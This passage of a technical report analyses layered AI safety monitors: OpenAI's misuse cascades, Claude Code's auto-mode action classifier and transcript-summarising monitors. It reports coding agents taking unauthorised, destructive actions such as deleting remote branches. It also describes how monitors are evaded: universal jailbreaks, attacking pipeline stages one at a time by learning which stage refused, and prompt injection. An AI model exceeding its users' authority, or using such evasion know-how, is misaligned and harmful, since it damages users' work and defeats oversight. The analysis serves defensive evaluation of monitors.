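The two recalls were measured on different kinds of content, so they shouldn't be multiplied to get the combined recall of about 80% that the recall rule would give. The topic classifier's 96.0% is its recall on all biology content, most of it harmless, measured against synthetic labels. Openly dangerous requests may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a virus, and disguised requests may be much harder. The reasoning monitor's test included attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand, so its recall on typical dangerous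 requests is probably higher than 83.8%.

On these figures, the judge looks like the weaker stage, at least for hard cases. OpenAI deliberately set the topic classifier's threshold for a recall of at least 95%, accepting that about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. The test doesn't show how the topic classifier performs when someone is trying to hide the topic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. For two of the three models in its next release, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Content now goes to the reasoning monitor if either the older topic classifier or one of the new classifiers flags it. Adding a classifier this way can't lower the first stage's recall if the old threshold stays the same, but it does send more harmless content to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra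 System Card* (2026) describes the same design.

The GPT-5.6 results cover the whole pipeline instead of each stage. On difficult examples, OpenAI measured these recalls:

| Field | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If all three columns describe the same conversations, the cybersecurity row shows that a second check adds little when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If their mistakes were independent, checks on the prompt and the answer would together catch about 95% of harmful conversations. The measured total is 80.6%, less than one percentage point above the answer check alone. In biology, independent checks would catch almost 99%, and the measured total is 94.8%. These figures don't distinguish between missed conversations that never reached the reasoning monitor and those it cleared.

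### Attacks on the whole system

The cybersecurity monitor also did badly against expert attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one it learned about, but the institute expected similar ones to turn up in further testing.

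In a separate experiment, OpenAI used automated searches to find a universal jailbreak and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%, and after further repairs it completed 0%. The safeguards thus stopped most of what the model's own training had failed to stop. The engineers had already studied this attack when they got the 0% result, so it gives little indication of how the safeguards would do against a new one.

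Sometimes the weak point is the software that connects the stages. The institute couldn't check OpenAI's repairs to the GPT-5.5 safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. Cunningham and colleagues found during their red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier is useless if it isn't running properly. They recommend testing the complete system as users encounter it, as well as each classifier.

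### Hiding which stage refused

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, raised its success rate against a pipeline of open-weight models from 0% to 71% by attacking the stages one at a time. This is much easier if the attacker can tell which stage refused a request, for example because the prompt classifier, the model and the answer classifier each produce a different message.

An operator can make it harder to tell which stage caused a refusal by wording every refusal the same way. Response times and answers that stop partway can also reveal the stage, and these are harder to hide in a cascade. Running every stage on every request would even out response times but remove the saving that justified the cascade. Holding back each answer until all the checks have finished would avoid interruptions, but users would wait longer for every reply.

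OpenAI gives selected testers information about its monitoring that it keeps from ordinary users. In the GPT-5.6 tests, outside testers could read the reasoning monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which OpenAI says real attackers couldn't see. For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing companies received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, and OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Astra is also much better at refusing than its predecessors, so this result isn't due to the monitor alone. Neither test measures how much it helps to withhold the information. That would require comparable teams to attack the same system with and without the feedback.

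OpenAI reports that FAR.AI's earlier testing of ChatGPT agent found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, each of which got past some of the layers but not all of them. Hiding which stage blocked a request might help, because if every refusal looks the same, an attacker can't easily tell a partial vulnerability from a complete failure and may abandon it. The operator's own logs should still record which stage acted, because the engineers need to know which layers have stopped working even when the last one still blocks the attack.

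## The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is a program in which one of Anthropic's Claude models works on a software project. The model acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to edit a file, run a shell command or fetch a web page. A bad tool call can do damage as soon as it runs. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, the model misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, it tried to run database migrations in production.

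Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command and edit. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers that August.

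### The route of one command

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's computer and some on a shared server. The agent lists the branches on the server and issues a shell command to delete several of them. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should block, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

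According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code first compares such a command with the user's own permission rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run at once. If no rule matches, Claude Code approves actions that only read data or only edit files in the project's directory. Deleting branches on a server does neither, so the command goes to the classifier.

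The classifier is a single model that runs once or twice. The first run is a fast filter, in which the model has instructions to err on the side of blocking and answers with one token, yes or no. If the answer is no, the command runs. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same material again with instructions to reason carefully before it decides. This is a cascade like those that screen for misuse, except that both stages use the same model.

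If the reasoning stage clears a command, the command runs. Otherwise the agent receives a denial with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no readable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Actions that skip the classifier

The permission rules and exemptions are a selecting first stage in front of the fast filter. Whatever they approve runs without any model checking it:

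| What runs without its own check | What limits the gap |
|---|---|
| Commands that match a user's allow rule | Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside |
| File reads and searches | The first read outside the project brings up a prompt in interactive sessions |
| Edits to files in the project | Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier |
| Tool calls inside a program that the agent writes in Code Mode, an optional feature | The classifier reviews the program once before it runs |

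Allow rules were potentially the largest gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run any command. If both figures are shares of all terminal users, almost everyone with an allow rule had a very broad one.

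Before auto mode, many people wrote broad approval rules to avoid repeatedly clicking "approve". In auto mode, these rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier, so Claude Code ignores them while the mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrower rules, such as one for the project's test command, stay in force. Even that rule may allow more than its author intended, because the command runs whatever the test files contain at the time.

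Anthropic describes its list of broad rules as a best effort and expects any such list to be incomplete. For months, until version 2.1.236, the list omitted allow rules for the whole Monitor tool, which Claude Code can also use to run shell commands. Such a rule let Monitor's commands skip the classifier.

Edits to project files are exempt because coding consists largely of such edits, and checking each one would slow the agent down. Users can also review them afterwards through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the exemption lets through. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 server-administration requests that deliberately left something unclear, such as which items to delete, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 were file edits inside the project, so the classifier never received them.

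Auto mode as a whole let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The classifier let through 70.3% of the ones it received. From these two figures, the recall rule gives the share of unauthorised actions that reached the classifier:

$$r_1 = \frac{R}{r_2} = \frac{1 - 0.810}{1 - 0.703} \approx 0.64$$

Out of every 100 unauthorised actions, about 36 were exempt from the classifier. The classifier approved another 45 and blocked 19. It let through more than the exemption did, but even a perfect classifier would have blocked only 64.

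The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect of the exemption. It kept the state of its simulated services in files, and when the expected command-line tool was unavailable, the agent edited those files directly. In a project whose files don't control anything live, an unwanted edit does less harm and is easier to undo. But the design does assume that dangerous actions go through the shell, as Ji and colleagues found.

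### What the classifier reads

The full record of a session, or *transcript*, contains the user's messages, the agent's own text, its tool calls and their results. Claude Code sends the classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls, without the descriptions that the agent attaches to those calls. Later versions also send CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and leave out read-only calls such as file searches.

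This is a converting first stage that deliberately discards information. It removes the agent's text because that text might persuade the classifier to allow an action it should block. For example, an agent trying to delete something may write that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier, or that the target definitely belongs to the agent.

The classifier's input leaves out tool results to guard against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, to redirect it from its user's task. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation". The classifier never reads the file, so the file can't influence it directly. It does see the command that would send the passwords, and can block it because the user never asked for it. The agent still reads the file, so a separate probe scans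 tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an injection.

Anthropic also tried other versions. When the classifier received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of real overeager actions, in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted. This is probably because the longer transcript was harder to read and the agent's framing had more influence. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The article gives no figures for these comparisons. The test set had only 52 actions, so a small difference could be due to chance, and because the agent's text and the tool results were added at the same time, the result doesn't show which of them made the classifier worse.

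Without tool results, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got its information. Suppose the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the job in a list of the user's own jobs, or it may have made the name up. The classifier can't distinguish these cases because any such list would be in the tool results that were removed. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection.

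A related problem arises when the agent hands part of its work to a second agent. In the second session, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any action they call for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user said. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case something that agent read has redirected it. If this check finds a problem, the report is still delivered, but with a warning added.

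### How much each stage missed

In March 2026 Anthropic published separate results for the fast filter and the whole classifier, which few operators do. The tests used 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, the 52 overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to an outsider (exfiltration).

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
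|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only what the filter flags, so its own miss rate has to be worked out. The filter flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions, and 83% remained blocked after both stages. The shares of dangerous actions that the reasoning stage received and then released are therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.83}{0.934} \approx 11\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{0.943}{0.982} \approx 4\%$$

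for overeager actions and exfiltration attempts. Of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts, the filter missed 18 and the reasoning stage released another 39. In both tests the later stage lost more than the first. A perfect reasoning stage would raise recall on overeager actions from 83% to 93.4%. A perfect filter would raise it only to about 89%, if the reasoning stage did as well on the extra actions it received.

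The reasoning stage is useful because it removes false alarms. In 10,000 ordinary calls, the filter alone would block about 850, while the two stages together block about 40. An agent that was blocked every dozen calls would be tiresome to use, and many users would presumably turn the protection off.

Both stages read the same transcript, so the second stage released actions the first had flagged because it judged them differently, not because it lacked information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In another kind of miss, the user had approved one similar action earlier. The classifier found what the article calls "approval-shaped evidence" and didn't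 check whether it covered the new action. Changes to the classifier's instructions either failed to fix this or had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits.

The figures for overeager actions are rough. If the 17% miss rate means 9 misses out of 52 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, so its miss rate would probably be higher on new actions. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it may lack the kind that nobody notices. The exfiltration figures are based on far more examples, but those examples are synthetic.

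### Requests that don't state their limits

Consent is hard to judge when the user hasn't said how far it extends. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Ji and colleagues' benchmark to test a later version of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. It missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, while the checkers in the other two products missed 93% and 80%.

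Most of these errors arose because the request didn't state the limits on what the agent could do. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. Anthropic's policy treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. A judge that followed this policy could have blocked more of the unauthorised actions, but it would also have blocked many authorised ones, because the request didn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

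Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. The 67% is higher than in the first test because the classifier's verdicts vary between runs. On the same 24 actions with unchanged requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three runs. When the agents repeated the tasks in full with the scope stated, none attempted an unauthorised action. These are best-case results, because the statements came from the answer key and were always complete.

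The researchers also measured what removing tool results costs. They ran nine models through a common checking procedure, modelled on Qwen Code's, and varied the material each one received. The pooled miss rates were:

| Material given to the checker | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool results added | 62% | 2% |
| Current owner and status of each target also added | 59% | 1% |

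Knowing who owns a file doesn't help a checker unless it has also been told whose files the agent may delete. A checker that has been told this still needs to know who owns the file. This was clearest for requests to cancel a job by its number, where the owner appeared only in an earlier tool result. When the scope was stated, the models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

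So provenance matters a good deal in some tasks. The test doesn't show that Anthropic should restore tool results, however, because none of the results contained planted instructions, the risk that led Anthropic to remove tool results. The test also used a procedure based on another company's product. In Claude Code itself, two misses remained after the scope was stated, and only one of them depended on a tool result.

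Using a stronger classifier model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code missed only 1 of the 24 unauthorised actions, but Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Comparison with human approval

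The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, but it may still be better than the person it replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was clearly better for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By August, Anthropic had evidence on how carefully people review actions.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

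In Anthropic's counts, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than auto mode alone.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own projects. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real overeager actions, because a command inserted at random is unlikely to resemble anything the user asked for, so the classifier has little reason to conclude that the user consented to it. The 89% is therefore not a good estimate of auto mode's recall in ordinary use. But the gap between 89% and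 13.6% is so wide that it would probably remain even after large corrections.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their judgement when a decision is rare and easy to understand.

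Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

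### Tests with prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This is mostly due to the models themselves. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models and 720 attempts on each, that is two successes in 2,160, so the classifier and the probe had almost nothing left to stop. The scenarios weren't trivial, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in Codex with full access. Codex's automatic reviewer reduced that to 5.83%, which is better evidence than the Claude result that an action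 checker can stop injections.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also a less precise result than it looks, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. With only 72 scenarios, the test can't rule out that attacks would succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. The software developer Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would study the current system. Later that month, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic didn't answer The Register's request for comment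 and hasn't publicly addressed the finding since.

### Giving selected facts back to the classifier

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, whose engineers responded mainly by giving the classifier information about whether a code repository is public or private, whether it contains unsaved work, and where each kind of data may go.

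Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure could overstate the improvement, because the engineers had studied some of the attacks. But if the old version also missed 12% of the unshared attacks, the changes Apollo observed there imply a new miss rate of about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to attacks the engineers hadn't studied. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false positives, or how much of the gain came from the added context rather than other adjustments.

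The classifier can be given specific facts instead of every tool result or none. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs a status check itself and tells the classifier whether there is unsaved work. Organisations can also attach notes to a tool's results for the classifier to read. In both cases, the information comes from software that the user or Anthropic controls. A note that copied text from a web page would bring back the risk of showing the classifier the tool results themselves.

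When a fact is still missing, a rule can make the classifier block the action instead of guessing. Some deletion commands name their target through a variable, a placeholder that the computer replaces with a real location when the command runs. If the transcript doesn't show the variable's value, the classifier can't determine what the command would delete, and Anthropic has instructed it to block. The agent can then repeat the command with the location written out.

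The documentation now also defines consent more precisely. To clear a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. Permission normally covers one action. The classifier should block some actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, whatever the user has said. These rules address the errors that Anthropic found in March, but the August article doesn't update the 17% figure for overeager actions, so the rules' effect on it is unknown.

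Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier looks for these limits in the transcript each time it checks an action. But in a long session, Claude Code may condense the earlier conversation to save space, and if the condensed version leaves out the user's message, the limit is lost. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies without consulting the transcript.

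## Summaries and extracts of agent transcripts

Claude Code condenses long sessions so that the agent can keep working. Some monitors also condense long sessions before passing them to the judge, and the component that does this is a converting first stage.

### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company expected some spam and fraud, but it also wanted to catch kinds of misuse nobody had predicted. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor Anthropic built for this purpose.

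*Hierarchical summarisation* means summarising each part of a long record and then summarising the summaries. Anthropic's monitor starts with single interactions, each a prompt and Claude's answer, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A language model reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one request, so the model can then read many together, usually all from one user, and write a usage summary. This summary breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews the case.

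The same method works on a single long session. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a recent version in which the monitor summarises each segment of the session and scores it for suspicion. It then merges the summaries and gives a new score without going back to the original record.

A judge that reads one interaction at a time can't detect some harms. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but a summary of several hundred interactions can show the judge that the account does little else.

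Anthropic had told the summariser to report anything overtly harmful, so the monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't list. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse Sumers and colleagues report was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. The incomplete 2% matters little for a click farm with 300 interactions, because about 294 of the summaries would still be complete enough. It matters more when a user does only one harmful thing, because the later layers can't recover what the summary of that interaction leaves out. The 2% is also an average over the whole sample, so the rate could be higher for harmful interactions, especially if the user has disguised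 them.

### An upload without its destination

Suppose a company's agent has to send a customer list to the company's accountants. In one session, it uploads the file to the accountants' website. In another, it uploads the same file to a public file-sharing site. A summariser might accurately describe both sessions as "The agent exported the customer list and uploaded it".

From that sentence, the judge can tell that the agent sent customer data somewhere, but not whether the right people received it. If 10 of 1,000 such uploads go to the wrong site, the judge can approve them all and miss the 10, or flag them all and raise 990 false alarms. Flagging half at random would catch about 5 bad uploads and raise about 495 false alarms. If the summary included the destination, the judge could compare it with the accountants' address and tell the bad uploads from the good ones.

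A careful judge could also ask for the original record, but has little reason to because the sentence seems complete and uploads are routine.

### A benchmark of computer-using agents

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) shows how much context can matter. The benchmark tested nine language models on 104 harmful tasks. Half required the agent to damage a computer, for example by disabling its firewall or deleting its logs. The other half were common malicious requests, such as writing fake news. Four models served as monitors. Each judged the agent as it worked, and a flag at any step counted as a detection.

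On the computer tasks, most combinations of agent and monitor had detection rates between 65% and 85%, with an average of 77%. These are the averages for each monitor across the nine agents:

| Monitor | Computer tasks, with instruction and reasoning | Computer tasks, actions only | Common malicious requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 69% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78% | 65% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 68% | 94% |
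| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72% | 58% | 91% |

In the actions-only test, the monitor saw neither the user's instruction nor the agent's reasoning. One instruction was to secretly copy pictures to another folder so that someone could steal them later. The agent's commands only created a folder and copied pictures into it, and the monitor judged them harmless. When it also saw the instruction and reasoning, it recognised the theft. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because the actions-only test left out tasks that an agent had refused immediately.

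More context occasionally made the monitor worse. In one case, an agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. The monitor flagged the commands when it received only those, but classified them as a legitimate stress test when it also received the agent's reasoning. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's text, partly because of this risk.

Tian and colleagues also tried hierarchical summarisation with two of the monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, watching a Claude Sonnet 4 agent. It improved detection by up to 13%, or five to seven more of the 52 computer tasks, depending on whether the 13% is relative or in percentage points. The gain was larger for Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model.

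This is evidence that summarising can help a judge, although it can also deprive the judge of information. Most sessions had about ten steps or fewer, so length wasn't a problem for the monitors. The summary probably helped by combining steps that looked harmless separately, much as it does with a click farm.

But every task in the benchmark was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show whether summarising made the monitors more accurate or just more likely to flag any transcript. The claim that stronger models benefit more is based on just two models. In the main test, the newest monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, did slightly worse than two older ones.

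### Reading the whole record

There seems to be less reason to summarise a transcript if a current model can read the whole record accurately. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on synthetic agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with tool calls and their results. In the condition where the monitors did best, accuracy was 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions, compared with 50% for chance. But two of the seven were almost perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores didn't predict this, so an operator has to test each monitor on sessions as long as the ones it will be used on.

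*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for models that were doing tasks instead of monitoring. The models had to keep track of a changing situation over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they received the full history, but not when they received a summary of the current state that the researchers had checked. An ordinary monitor can't assume that its own summaries are accurate. Looking for misconduct also differs from keeping track of a situation, because the important evidence may be a single command that a summary of the current state would leave out.

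According to *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), Kale and colleagues found that combining hierarchical summaries with a monitor that reads the session in order helps weaker models monitor stronger agents.

These results don't show whether a given monitor should read summaries or full records. An operator could test this by giving the monitor both versions of the same long sessions, some harmful and some harmless, and comparing its misses and false alarms. If the monitor did worse on the full records, their length would be the likely cause. If it did worse on the summaries, the operator could look for what they had left out.

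### Sending only selected actions to the judge

Another way to reduce the amount of reading is to keep the original record and have the judge check only the riskier actions. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built such a monitor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Before each action runs, the monitor applies fixed rules to determine whether to send it to a language model, called the auditor.

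Some rules match on the pending action alone, such as a shell command that contains certain words. Others match on a combination, such as an agent that has read sensitive data and is about to send something out. If any rule matches, the auditor receives the action, the task description and some recent records. These include the agent's own text in full but only the beginning or a shortened version of ordinary tool output, so this monitor converts as well as selects.

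A second language model wrote the rules and the auditor's instructions. It started with one broad rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Over five rounds, it studied the monitor's mistakes and proposed revisions, and the researchers kept each revision that raised this score:

$$J = r - f - 0.1\,\frac{C}{C_0}$$

Here $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-positive rate, $C$ is the number of tokens used per session and $C_0$ is the number used at the start. Halving token use from $C_0$ therefore adds 0.05 to the score, which offsets a loss of 5 percentage points of recall.

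Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 149 recorded sessions of office work from a public benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor. The counts below are calculated from their percentages:

| | Every action audited | Original broad rule | Tuned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sessions caught, out of 81 | 66 | 30 | 59 |
| Safe sessions flagged, out of 68 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Audits per session | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
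| Tokens per session | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens than the full audit, but it caught 72.8% of the unsafe sessions, compared with 81.5% for the full audit. The full audit caught ten unsafe sessions that the tuned version missed, so the tuned version must have caught three that the full audit missed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eleven.

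In five of those ten sessions, the rules skipped the action that had led the full audit to flag the session. The skipped actions were a software upgrade, a Python command that contained none of the listed words, a final report, and two mouse clicks. The clicks resemble the upload without its destination. The log identified each button by a number instead of its label, so no rule could have determined what the agent clicked. Recording the label would fix this without changing the rules or the auditor.

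In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. The tuned version missed 22 unsafe sessions in total, and the full audit, which checked every action, also missed 12 of them. Better selection alone would therefore have caught about 5 of the 22, so the judge was the weaker stage in this test.

The selection also had a less obvious drawback, because it skipped mildly suspicious actions that could together have triggered a flag. The monitor flags a session after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. The full audit's advantage came from collecting more "suspicious" verdicts. If only "malicious" verdicts had counted, the full audit would have caught 50 unsafe sessions and the tuned version 51. The extra "suspicious" verdicts also caused three of the full audit's eight false alarms.

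Zhang and colleagues counted a record as flagged whenever Anthropic's own safety filters refused to process it, so some detections didn't reflect a judgement by the monitor. Of the tuned version's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal. Without refusals, it would have caught at least 45 of the 81 unsafe sessions, or 55.6%, and the full audit at least 52. In one case, a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" triggered the filter, and removing that word ended the refusal. Treating refusals as flags is a sensible precaution, but an operator would need to count them separately, because a change in the provider's filters could change the monitor's recall.

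Results varied between groups of sessions. Recall was 95.0% on the development sessions used for tuning and 78.0% on a validation set that shared many tasks with them. The monitor flagged 24.2% of safe sessions in the validation set, compared with 5.9% in the main test. The researchers excluded sessions on which the benchmark's two safety labels disagreed, so the main test probably contained fewer borderline cases than real work does.

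In two simulated multi-agent systems, the tuned monitor caught all 20 attacks and flagged none of the 20 harmless sessions. It used 82% fewer tokens than a full audit in one system and 86% fewer in the other. Most of the savings came from the harmless sessions, in which the agents did nothing sensitive. An operator whose agents routinely delete files or handle passwords would save less.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activations

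A monitor can also work from a model's activations, which may contain signs of a plan or suspicion that never appears in the transcript. A probe reduces the activations to a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn them into text that a person or another model can read.

Their system uses two language models. One receives the activation at a single token and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards a close match, which encourages the first model to include whatever the second needs. The researchers measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

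$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lost 20–40% of the variation. The score doesn't show whether the lost part would matter to a monitor.

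The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the system named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. So if a description of the agent in the earlier example mentioned an upload of customer data, the upload would be more reliable than the stated destination. The researchers could check only claims about the text, because there is no independent record of what a model was thinking.

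Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each session and flagged the session if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of sessions in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

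In one evaluation, however, the method flagged fewer sessions than simply reading the model's output did. The model had stated its suspicion in a short passage of a response several thousand tokens long, and the random sample of tokens usually missed it. If the passage is 50 tokens out of 5,000, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of it. A video monitor that skips frames has the same problem. Sampling more tokens would help, but even the tokens next to the passage produced descriptions with no sign of suspicion.

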